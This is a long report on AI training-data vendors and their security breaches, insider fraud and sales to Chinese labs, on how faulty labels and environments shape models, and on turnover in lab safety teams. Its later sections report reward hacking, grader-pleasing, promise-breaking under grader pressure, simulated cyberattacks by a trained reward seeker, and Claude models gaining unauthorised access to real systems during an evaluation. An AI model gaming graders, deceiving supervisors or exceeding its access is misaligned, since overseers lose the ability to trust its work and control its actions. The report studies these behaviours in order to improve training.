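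Most details about what was taken come from people with a motive to exaggerate. Another hacking group, Lapsus$, claimed to have about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. It posted samples that appeared to include Slack messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples make some theft likely but don't confirm the total.

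For the labs, the worst possibility was that the files included their specifications and scoring rules. In April, Kannegieter wrote in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that it was unclear how much of the stolen material was training data or trade secrets rather than information about the experts. The hackers allegedly wanted $1 million for a non-exclusive copy, less than the daily total Mercor was paying its contractors at the time, which was more than $1.5 million.

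Meta paused its projects with Mercor indefinitely, reportedly because it feared the breach had exposed how it trains its models. Meta made no public statement. It had still not resumed them by 22 July, according to 茄子, and it is unclear whether it has since. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects with Mercor running.

Mercor kept growing after losing Meta, and its annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June. Labs that needed lawyers and doctors that spring apparently thought stopping work would be worse than risking another leak. Mercor may also have told them that the breach had not touched their files, but neither Mercor nor the labs have published such a finding.

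On 1 April a plaintiff in Hawaii filed a class action against Mercor in California, claiming that the company's poor security had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft. The Wall Street Journal counted at least seven class actions within two weeks, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*. Some of the claims go beyond the breach. One plaintiff accuses Mercor of collecting biometric data, interview recordings and records of workers' computer use, and sharing them with partners. Others allege that Mercor trained customers' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor called the accusations speculative and promised to refute them in court.

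If that last claim is true, the labs may have unknowingly trained models on a third company's property. The claim remains unproven, but it is similar to Foody's concession about former employers' documents.

### Insiders

Intruders can also get into a data vendor by being hired. Five former Mercor employees told Forbes that staff had suspected since November 2024 that North Korean operatives were working for the company under stolen identities, in some cases on projects for US labs such as Anthropic. Forbes Croatia's *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi* reports that one reviewer saw what looked like an office in an applicant's video interview, with several people wearing identical headsets. A second applicant's video showed the same room from another angle.

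The suspected operatives were reportedly among Mercor's best programmers, and one source said they worked up to 80 hours a week. A lab that relies on the quality of the work to spot bad contractors could therefore miss them. One of the first suspects was a trusted project lead, whom Mercor dismissed after its fraud checks confirmed the suspicion. Staff worried that such people could see which kinds of data the labs valued most. Mercor now uses the identity-checking company Persona and describes its detection systems as the best in the industry.

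Former Mercor employees told Forbes that the manager of its Anthropic account had hired a brother and father as "experts" and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Mercor said it had recovered the money and that no customer had lost any. Two sources said Anthropic did not know about the incident. Mercor had grown from fewer than 40 employees to almost 300 in about a year, so it was as short of experienced supervisors as a fast-growing lab, and it held several labs' secrets.

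### Selling to Chinese labs

Data vendors have always worked for competing labs, and a US lab might lose more from a leak to another US lab than from a leak abroad. But sales to China have drawn far more political attention, because the US government restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China but hardly restricts training data.

In August 2026 Forbes reported that China's six largest AI labs spend about $500 million a year with US data vendors. It named Surge, Mercor, Turing and the smaller AfterQuery as suppliers, and Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance among the buyers, according to Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*. Mercor declined to comment, and AfterQuery and Surge said they don't disclose their customers, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk.

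The $500 million figure is second-hand. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) explains that two entrepreneurs told Forbes they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, and that it covers all kinds of data work. AfterQuery reportedly gets at least $50 million a year from Chinese labs, half of its revenue. Chinese customers accounted for about 2 percent of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter, or about $40 million a year at its June revenue rate. Surge, Turing and smaller vendors would have to earn the remaining $400 million or so. That is possible, but Surge's annualised revenue was only about $1 billion at the start of the year, so either China would have to be a large part of its business or many smaller vendors would have to sell there.

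ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an investigation published in November, linked nine vendors to Chinese labs, though the evidence was stronger for some than for others. ChinaTalk saw data indicating that Mercor had sold RL environments for software engineering to Alibaba. The investigation did not establish that any vendor had sold environments for cyberattacks or biology, the subjects that would worry governments most.

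Vendors earn most by selling a finished environment quickly to as many labs as possible, because it costs almost nothing to copy and loses value as models improve. Chinese labs reportedly ask for the products that Anthropic and OpenAI have already bought, because someone else has paid to find the faults. A US lab can pay extra for exclusive rights, which stop the vendor from reselling that environment, but the vendor's engineers still know which mistakes to avoid when they build a similar one for the next customer. Surge's website advertises environments by "the same experts behind our frontier-lab work".

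It is uncertain how much this helps Chinese labs. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that Surge's environments played a major part in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Mercor has published a test of its own tasks on a version of Qwen, Alibaba's model. Training on 1,928 of them raised the model's success rate on 480 separate tasks from 16 to 27 percent. By the vendor's own measurement, then, a fairly small purchase can make a real difference to the skill it covers. The test isn't evidence that Mercor sold tasks to Alibaba, and Mercor's guide doesn't mention a sale.

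Dagher, a law and philosophy student at Yale, finds that almost no US law covers these sales. A 2025 Justice Department rule bans or restricts bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China, but it exempts data that doesn't relate to an individual, including trade secrets, so it normally wouldn't cover a set of contract rubrics. Dagher proposes extending the rule to ban sales to listed Chinese developers and to make vendors check who owns each of their other customers and what that customer will train. He argues that this would be easier to enforce than most data rules because vendors have few customers and thousands of contractors who could claim a reward for reporting violations.

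Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, said vendors that help a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies should not get US government contracts, according to King's *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (2026). Surge has worked for the US Air Force and Army and reportedly supplies Tencent, which is on the list but disputes its inclusion, according to Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026). Nobody has shown that Surge passed anything between the US military and Tencent.

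Opponents argue that restrictions would slow AI development worldwide and strengthen the largest American companies. China may also impose its own restrictions, since its commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba and others about keeping important training data in the country. A US ban would do little to help a lab that is mainly worried about another American lab.

In early December founders of micro1 and Scale, rival vendors that stand to gain if Mercor loses customers, publicly attacked Mercor over its Chinese sales. Foody replied that these sales brought in less than 1 percent of revenue and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to Kulikova (2026), in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. The reported figure for the second quarter was 2 percent, but the two figures may cover different periods. Mercor doesn't seem to be giving up on Chinese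 customers. It plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese developers, according to two people who spoke to Osawa, in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

### What can a lab do about it?

The usual protection is to buy from several vendors. This helps if one of them fails or changes owner, but it also gives more companies something to leak. Suppose each vendor has a 5 percent chance of a serious breach in any year, independently of the others. With n vendors, the chance of at least one breach is

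1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

| Vendors, with equal orders | Orders interrupted if one vendor stops | Chance of at least one breach in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5% |
| 4 | 25% | 19% |
| 12 | 8% | 46% |

The 5 percent is invented, but the pattern is the same for any such figure. Anthropic reportedly has a dozen or more suppliers of environments, so it would be near the bottom of the table.

The harm depends on how the lab divides its secrets among vendors. If each of 12 vendors knows only a different twelfth of the secrets, breaches happen more often but each exposes less, so the average loss is the same as with one vendor. If all 12 have the lab's general scoring guide, any one of them can leak it. A lab that cares mostly about secrecy should therefore give legal work to one vendor and medical work to another. But then no other vendor already knows its standards for legal work and can take over,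 and having such a replacement is the main reason to use a second vendor.

Vendors that use the same software could be breached together. The LiteLLM compromise exposed thousands of companies in the same week. Contractors also move between vendors, so two suppliers may employ the same lawyer. Dagher cites an industry count in which four US companies hold more than 75 percent of the market, so a lab that leaves one of them will probably end up at another that its competitors use.

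A vendor can give each customer's project its own staff, files and passwords, which would limit what one careless manager or stolen password could expose. This does less to stop managers from carrying experience from one customer's project to another's, because good project managers are scarce and a vendor has a strong incentive to move them to whichever project is in trouble.

Security audits would probably have caught Scale's open documents, since anyone who checked the sharing settings could have found them. But an annual audit would not have caught an infected program that was online for 40 minutes. To protect against that, a vendor needs daily habits, such as waiting before it installs new versions of software and giving each program only the passwords it needs. Deleting old interviews and identity documents would also help, since such material made up about three-quarters of the stolen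 data, if Lapsus$ described it accurately. Kannegieter argues that the US government should also give important vendors the kind of security help that the National Security Agency already offers to defence contractors.

Contracts can require a vendor to report breaches and fraud quickly, keep named staff off rivals' projects for some months, and return or delete files if a competitor buys a stake. Labs rarely publish these contracts, so it is hard to know how many already include such terms. With a reporting requirement, Anthropic might have learned about the bonus payments. But damages can't make up for a lost training method, and a vendor with thin margins couldn't pay much anyway.

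The last option is to show the vendor less. A lab can keep some material off the vendor's systems by using a private platform such as OpenAI's Feather, and it can choose not to tell the vendor how it will use the data. This protects secrets even if all other safeguards fail. But a vendor that doesn't know what the model gets wrong, or what the lab plans to do with the tasks, is less able to write useful tasks or notice its own mistakes.

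## How do faults in bought data reach the models?

If a lawyer accidentally picks the worse of two contract reviews, the data becomes slightly less informative, and the lab can make up for this by buying more labels. If most of the lawyers make the same mistake, or the rubric gives points for the wrong thing, the model learns the mistake, and buying more data with the same mistake reinforces it.

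### What careless answers cost

According to *Feeding the machine*, when Edwin Chen worked at Google, Twitter and Facebook before founding Surge, vendors sent him data full of wrong labels from badly paid people who didn't know the subject. Experts can be careless too, and some contractors on OpenAI's projects have let AI do the work. Unclear instructions also cause faults. If a lab asks lawyers to choose the more useful of two reviews without saying who will use it, one may choose the review that suits a client and another the one that suits a colleague. Their labels will conflict even though both worked carefully.

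The cost of random error is easy to work out. Suppose a share p of careful lawyers would prefer Review A to Review B, and carelessness flips a share e of all judgments. The share of labels in favour of A is then

p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

which rearranges to

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

If 60 percent of careful lawyers prefer A, its true lead over an even split is 10 points. If 20 percent of the judgments are flipped, only 56 percent of the labels favour A, and the lead shrinks to 6 points. The chance variation in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so a lab needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to detect the smaller lead equally clearly, where e is the share of judgments flipped. In this example, the lab needs about 2.8 times as many.

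| Judgments flipped | What remains of a 10-point lead | Labels needed, compared with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 points | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 8 points | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 6 points | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 4 points | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 2 points | 25 times |

If a comparison takes a lawyer 15 minutes, it costs about $32 at the $127 an hour estimated earlier for Mercor. Ten thousand perfect comparisons would cost about $320,000. With 20 percent error, the lab would have to spend about $880,000 to learn as much. Each label with 10 percent error is worth nearly 1.8 times as much as one with 20 percent error, so a vendor with lower prices can easily cost the lab more for the same information. The formula assumes that errors are equally likely on every question. People probably make more mistakes on long and difficult contracts, which labs most want them to judge, so an average error rate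 can understate the damage.

### Mistakes that experts share

Suppose three lawyers each independently misjudge 10 percent of the answers. The majority will be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). But if all three learned the rule on liability caps from the same out-of-date handbook, they will all make the same mistake, and asking three is no better than asking one.

Most cases fall somewhere in between. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, then n labels carry about as much information as

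n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten labels are worth about 3.6 independent labels, and no number of them is ever worth more than five. AI-written answers are a particular danger here, because contractors who secretly use the same chatbot will all copy its mistakes.

Experts can also share a preference for answers that merely look good. *Feeding the machine* notes that models trained on preference data tend to pick up simple tricks, such as telling users they have made an excellent point, instead of harder habits, such as checking facts against reliable sources. The judge models that learn from such data can add shortcuts of their own. *RightDiff* (2026) compared judges trained only on which of two answers had won with judges also rewarded for identifying the real differences between the answers. Over 200 training steps, both kinds earned similar rewards for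 picking the winner. But the judges trained only on verdicts gave reasons that drifted steadily away from the real differences, and they came to guess from surface cues, which a lab could miss if it tested only their verdicts.

A faulty rubric is worse than a faulty label because its error affects the score every time the model attempts the task. If the contract rubric had given 8 points for the list of addresses and 2 for the liability cap, every training step on that task would have pushed the model towards clerical work, however carefully the judge applied the criteria.

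### How vendors and labs look for faults

The usual way to find careless work is to have two people label the same items and compare the results. Simple agreement can look better than it is, though, because people who pass nearly everything will often agree by luck. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two people agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two lawyers mark 100 contract reviews as pass or fail:

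| | Second lawyer: pass | Second lawyer: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **First lawyer: pass** | 80 | 5 |
| **First lawyer: fail** | 5 | 10 |

They agree on 90 percent of the reviews. But each passed 85 percent of them, so by chance they would agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than chance.

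Kappa also gives a rough estimate of how many extra labels a lab needs because of errors. If passes and fails are equally common, and both people err independently at the same rate e, kappa equals (1 − 2e)². The lab then needs about 1/kappa times as many labels as it would with perfect ones. A kappa of 0.64, for example, implies 10 percent error and 1.6 times as many labels. But kappa measures only agreement, so two lawyers who paste every question into the same chatbot could score close to 1 even if its answers are wrong.

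Vendors can check workers by slipping in questions whose answers they already know. With 20 such questions, a worker with a 5 percent error rate has only a 36 percent chance of getting them all right, so a vendor that demanded perfection would lose nearly two-thirds of these good workers. If it dismissed only people who missed four or more, it would keep 98 percent of them but catch only 59 percent of workers with a 20 percent error rate. Hidden questions are therefore better at finding people who aren't trying than at ranking those who are. If the answer key is wrong, they also penalise workers who answer correctly.

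A second expert can catch a wrong answer key or an ambiguous instruction, provided they solve the task instead of just reading the answer. Reviewers are worse at finding loopholes, because they see one or two answers while a model in training may try thousands.

That is the main reason for trial training runs. A lab trains a small model on a sample of the new data, reads its highest-scoring answers, and gives the model a separate test that the rubric's authors didn't write. In the medical experiment described earlier, only the separate test showed that the answers had got worse. But trial runs use computing power, and a small model may not find a loophole that a larger one will.

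### What audits of two benchmarks found

Labs and vendors keep most of their training data private, which makes complaints about it hard to assess. Reports that TBD Lab was dissatisfied with Scale's data, for example, included no error rate. Public benchmarks are easier to check, and many are written by experts like those that vendors hire.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which Scale AI helped build, contains 2,500 questions by specialists in dozens of academic subjects. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that makes AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and outside experts to audit the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers and supported about 50 percent, while the other 20 percent depended on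 interpretation.

Scale replied with its own check and revised the paper on the exam. It found that experts disputed about 18 percent of the answers in a similar group of questions, or 25 percent if one expert's objection was enough. So much of the gap between the two audits may come from how many people have to object before an answer counts as wrong. Neither of Scale's figures covers the exam's questions in other subjects, such as mathematics.

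The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers of the original questions spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check its accuracy fully. Ríos puts more weight on the organisers' decision to keep only questions that leading models got wrong. A model will nearly always "fail" a question whose official answer is false, so this rule favours faulty questions. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong official answer. If models fail 48 of those 50 and 190 of the 950 sound ones, the organisers keep 238 questions, and the share with wrong official answers rises from 5 to about 20 percent.

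The same thing can happen when a lab orders tasks that its model seldom passes. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent. That minimum would remove tasks that nobody can pass, but it would let through tasks that a model passes only by cheating.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, shows how many faults can get past careful reviewers. OpenAI made it in 2024 from real bugs in open-source software and had three experts independently review each of the 1,699 candidate tasks. A model passes a task if its fix satisfies hidden tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI went back to 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team verified any fault they reported.

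They found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent). In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct repairs. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the instructions. In 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the instructions. For one of these tasks, the instructions described a single fault in a mathematical program, but the tests also covered two others. The remaining 5.1 percent had miscellaneous problems.

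OpenAI had picked the 138 tasks because o3 struggled with them, so the 59.4 percent error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16 percent, are faulty. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and that models from three companies could reproduce parts of the published solutions from memory. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels "Flawed".

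OpenAI built this benchmark itself from public material, so its faults aren't evidence about vendors. But they do show that three reviewers per task can all miss the same problem, and many data orders get fewer reviewers than that. The reviewers probably all saw what a sensible fix would look like and didn't notice that the tests would reject it.

### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

A broken task can do more harm in training than in a benchmark, where it lowers a good model's score. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming task whose tests reject every correct repair. If all 16 fail, the lab has only wasted computing power. But if one attempt passes the tests through a trick, only that attempt earns a reward, and training makes the model more likely to use the trick again.

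Tasks with too few checks have the same weakness. Aakash Sabharwal, Scale's head of engineering, said in *Feeding the machine* that an environment for sending email should check more than one action. If it checks only that a message was sent, a model can get full marks by sending an empty one.

*Beam Model Technical Report* gives a formula for how fast such a behaviour spreads when the training algorithm compares several answers to the same prompt, as in the contract example:

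Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is how far above the average those attempts score (in standard deviations), and κη is a constant for the training recipe, unrelated to Cohen's kappa. Δθ is how much the behaviour's weight grows with each batch, on a logarithmic scale. A trick that appears in 1 percent of attempts and scores 2 standard deviations above average gains as much per batch as a real improvement that appears in 10 percent and scores 0.2 above. A loophole that no attempt has found has no effect, so a fault can go unnoticed in a lab's data until a more capable model exploits it.

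The Beam team estimated the constant from one run and then predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. The team also used measurements taken before reinforcement learning began to predict whether a misbehaviour would spread or die out under different scoring rules. A lab could use this method to test a new batch of tasks with little compute, though only for kinds of cheating that it has thought to measure.

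The most detailed account of such faults at a frontier lab is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February 2026, while training Mythos Preview, the company noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had learned to do this in environments that did mention one. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic threw away three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

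By spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each flag, and faults accumulated faster than staff could fix them. In April the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software and the review process, and it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for faults such as loopholes, broken tasks and wrong settings. Each flagged environment had to pass a new review before returning to training.

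This figure counts flags from a company checking its own work, so the true share of faulty environments may be higher or lower. Anthropic found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, and says that other faulty environments went undetected.

### From cheating on a task to pleasing the grader

A model that learns to fool one set of tests may just write bad code or, more worryingly, learn a general habit of doing whatever scores well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a 2025 Anthropic study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that training on open reward hacking makes models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. They add that rewording the training prompts so that the rewarded behaviour is closer to the intended one can partly reduce the effect.

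Anthropic tested the idea on a larger scale in August 2026. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a model the size of Claude Opus that was trained on 80 of the company's real environments, all with known loopholes. The model learned to cheat in training. In simulations, it then took seriously harmful actions to get a better score, including attacks on computer systems. Before this training, the model never launched such attacks. The trained model seemed well behaved where there was no clear grader to satisfy, so it could easily have passed ordinary safety tests.

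All 80 environments in the experiment had loopholes, whereas Anthropic flagged only about a tenth of those in production, so the experiment is closer to a worst case than to a normal training run. Anthropic suspects that its investment in checking prevented worse incidents with its released models. This is plausible, since those models misbehaved less in the simulations, but the conclusion also suits the company. Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the only cause of misbehaviour.

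Højmark and colleagues, from the testing organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for the same habit in a model that nobody had deliberately taught to cheat. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Pleasing the grader and doing what the developers intend usually call for the same behaviour, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is aiming for, so the researchers made the two conflict. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents in which the grader wanted tasks finished by any means and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained another copy on documents that swapped the two preferences.

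Each copy then got a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the effect of this belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Tests with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code, showed a similar trend on average, though its strength varied by task.

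The o3 result doesn't show that faulty tasks caused the change. Sound tasks also reward a model for working out what the grader will score highly, and the researchers did not trace the change to particular environments. Their experiment with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, provides more direct evidence. After they deliberately trained it to cheat on tests, its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points, up from 33.

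The effect may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The models, training tasks and amount of training all differ, and one person's course project can't establish which difference matters.

Researchers are now trying to predict when such habits will spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A similar study, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), tracked 15 internal features of a model while it learned to solve school mathematics problems, with rewards based only on correct answers. Whether a feature tended to accompany correct answers at the start was associated with whether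 training strengthened or weakened it, but not with how much. A harmless-looking quirk in bought data could spread in the same way if it happens to appear mostly in good answers, even when no rubric rewards it.

More varied training tasks may also make reward-seeking more likely, as they do in the simple mathematical model of *Physics of RL*. Asking what the grader will check can raise an AI model's score in both an accounting task and a contract task, while a trick for one accounting program is useless in the contract task. If the result holds for real AI models, a lab that buys many kinds of environment to make its model more broadly useful may also strengthen this habit, even if each environment is sound. A toy model is weak evidence for that, and buying fewer kinds of environment could make the lab's model less broadly useful.

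The newest models cheat less. The security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios that offered a chance to cheat, and GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1 percent of the time, while several other companies' models did so at least 10 percent of the time. If each chance were independent, an agent that meets 20 such chances in a day would cheat at least once on about 15 percent of days at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate and 57 percent at the Claude models' rate.

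### Who made the faulty tasks, and who checked them?

Anthropic does not say how many of its faulty environments it bought. It refers to environments that their "owners" had built, which suggests that staff made at least some of them, but it also reportedly buys from more than a dozen vendors. There is therefore no basis for blaming either staff or vendors. The lab is still responsible for the final check, because it decides what goes into training.

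One fault known to have come from an outside source was in a test rather than in training data. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Someone had mistakenly left internet access open in another organisation's evaluation environment, and the models had been told they had no internet access. Anthropic accepted that it had relied too heavily on the environment's settings and should have had several layers of protection.

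Reviewers check less thoroughly when they are rushed. Suppose monitors flag 100 environments a week and each flag takes four hours to investigate. Ten reviewers can just keep up in a 40-hour week. If the lab produces twice as many environments, the reviewers must either leave half the flags for later or spend only two hours on each. Dismissing a flag takes less time than proving that a loophole exists, so under pressure more real faults will probably get through. If most flags are false alarms, even a conscientious reviewer may start to expect the next one to be false too.

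Staff turnover could add to this. The person who wrote the contract order knows why the rubric deducts 6 points for an invented clause, but a successor may find the number odd and remove the deduction. If the vendor's project manager leaves too, there may be no one left who remembers what the lab meant. New staff can also help, as in March's model of learning, because they may question a rule that everyone else has stopped noticing.

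Anthropic's staff was more than doubling each year when its checks fell behind, but the company blames the pace of production and years of untidy code, and does not mention inexperienced reviewers. Anthropic gives no figures for its reviewers' length of service, and OpenAI gives none for the people who approved the faulty programming tasks. Hancock and colleagues found a weak link between turnover and poorer quality and safety in other industries. This is the closest measurement, but it may not apply to AI labs.

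A lab could measure how reviewers' experience affects the number of faults they miss. If it records who approved each environment and later finds the faults, it can compare how often new and experienced reviewers missed them. It would have to assign environments to reviewers at random, because managers may otherwise give the hardest ones to their most experienced people, who would then appear to miss more.

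## What do growth and turnover do to safety work?

In spring 2026 Anthropic produced training environments faster than its reviewers could vet them, so it stopped changing the environments for about a month to let the checks catch up. Any lab that grows quickly can run into this problem. Safety work also depends on people who remember why a test exists or what the lab once promised, and those people can leave.

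Growth and turnover could weaken safety work in four ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

| Possible effect | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Lost knowledge of past tests and promises | A test lapses, or a lab drops a promise, after the people responsible leave and nobody takes over |
| Safety teams grow more slowly than the research they check | Yearly counts of safety and research staff, or a growing backlog of unchecked work |
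| Less time for testing | The number of days between a finished model and its release, and the hours of testing in that time |
| Less willingness to object | Counts of internal complaints, or anonymous staff surveys, before and after a dismissal |

Labs publish very little about how growth and turnover affect safety work. There is good evidence that safety checks have sometimes fallen behind research, but no good evidence that a shortage of safety staff was the cause. Evidence for the other effects comes mostly from press reports and from people who resigned or were dismissed.

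### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI closed the team that week and said it was integrating the group more deeply into its research.

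Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left OpenAI, including two it had reportedly dismissed over alleged leaks. Only three of the ten people who contributed to a December 2023 post about the team's research grants, not counting administrators and press staff, were still at OpenAI. SignalFire's figures imply that OpenAI loses 18 percent of its staff a year, and at that rate you would expect fewer than one of the ten to leave in five months. But these ten had shared reasons to leave, such as the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023.

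By Leike's account, the shortage of promised computing power began before the resignations, so it is hard to blame turnover for it. But closing the team did remove the group with the strongest claim to that computing power and the most reason to hold OpenAI to its promise.

OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests whether models could contribute to catastrophes such as biological attacks, has also had several leaders. OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down about eight months later to work on healthcare, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI said it had put safety governance under a committee whose leaders serve one-year terms, to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with fresh views.

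In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Preparedness team the month before and moved its senior staff to other teams. OpenAI denied this, saying its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The two accounts may describe the same change. People can keep running their tests after a central team splits up, but it becomes less clear who should notice a risk that no single new team covers.

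Ordinary turnover does little damage if several people know a test well. According to SignalFire, about a third of OpenAI's hires leave within two years, so that is roughly the chance of losing the only person who understands a test in that time. If three people understand it and each decides independently whether to leave, the chance of losing all three is 3.6 percent (0.33³). But a reorganisation or a group resignation can remove all three at once, and OpenAI's safety teams have had both.

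Safety checks can lapse without anyone noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic then revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk. The commentary doesn't link the gap to departures, and no link between a lapse at OpenAI and a particular departure has been publicly established. The departures are well documented, but the loss of knowledge is inferred from them.

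### Safety staff at xAI and Meta

Two unnamed former xAI employees told The Verge in February 2026 that the company neglected safety. One described its safety organisation as dead, and the other said Elon Musk wanted to make Grok less restrained. Musk replied on X that safety was everyone's job, not a separate department's. The former employees complained more about Musk's priorities than about turnover. If they were right, xAI's safety work would probably have been weak even if all its founders had stayed.

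Meta tried to add safety expertise by hiring a group that already worked together. In June 2026 it recruited Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, the founders of the AI security start-up Virtue AI, and other members of their team. Virtue made guardrails that limit what a model can do once deployed, and tools that attack a model to find its weaknesses. It had worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government's standards institute. Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, Meta's head of AI products, and Koyejo to the head of its FAIR research lab, according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*.

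Four months later Meta let them go. A spokesman, Andy Stone, blamed clashing work styles and said Meta's AI division remained focused on safety, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*. The founders' account isn't public. Meta released Muse Wonder, its strongest model, ten days after Gold's report, but there is no evidence that losing the group led it to test the model less. On Brooks's reasoning, Meta put effort into introducing the group to its systems and then lost most of the benefit.

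### Have the checks kept pace?

The most direct way to measure the effect would be to compare the number of safety staff with the number of researchers each year, but labs don't publish regular counts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that about 16 remained. Thirty people would have been about 4 percent of OpenAI's staff in late 2023. The same share in March 2026 would have been about 175 people, but there is no public figure for how many people did this work then.

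The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, grades AI companies on safety. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. OpenAI and DeepMind had both improved slightly since the summer, so growth had not obviously made their safety practices worse. But the index relies heavily on published policies and disclosures, which a lab can improve without hiring staff to carry out the policies.

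A safety team can double every year and still fall behind the research staff. Suppose a lab starts with 100 researchers and 10 safety staff. If the research staff grows by 152 percent a year, Zeki's rate for Anthropic, the lab has 635 researchers and 40 safety staff after two years. Each safety worker then has to check the work of about 16 researchers instead of 10. Faster research also adds to the load, unless AI speeds up testing too, because a lab that improves its models twice as fast has to do twice as much testing a year.

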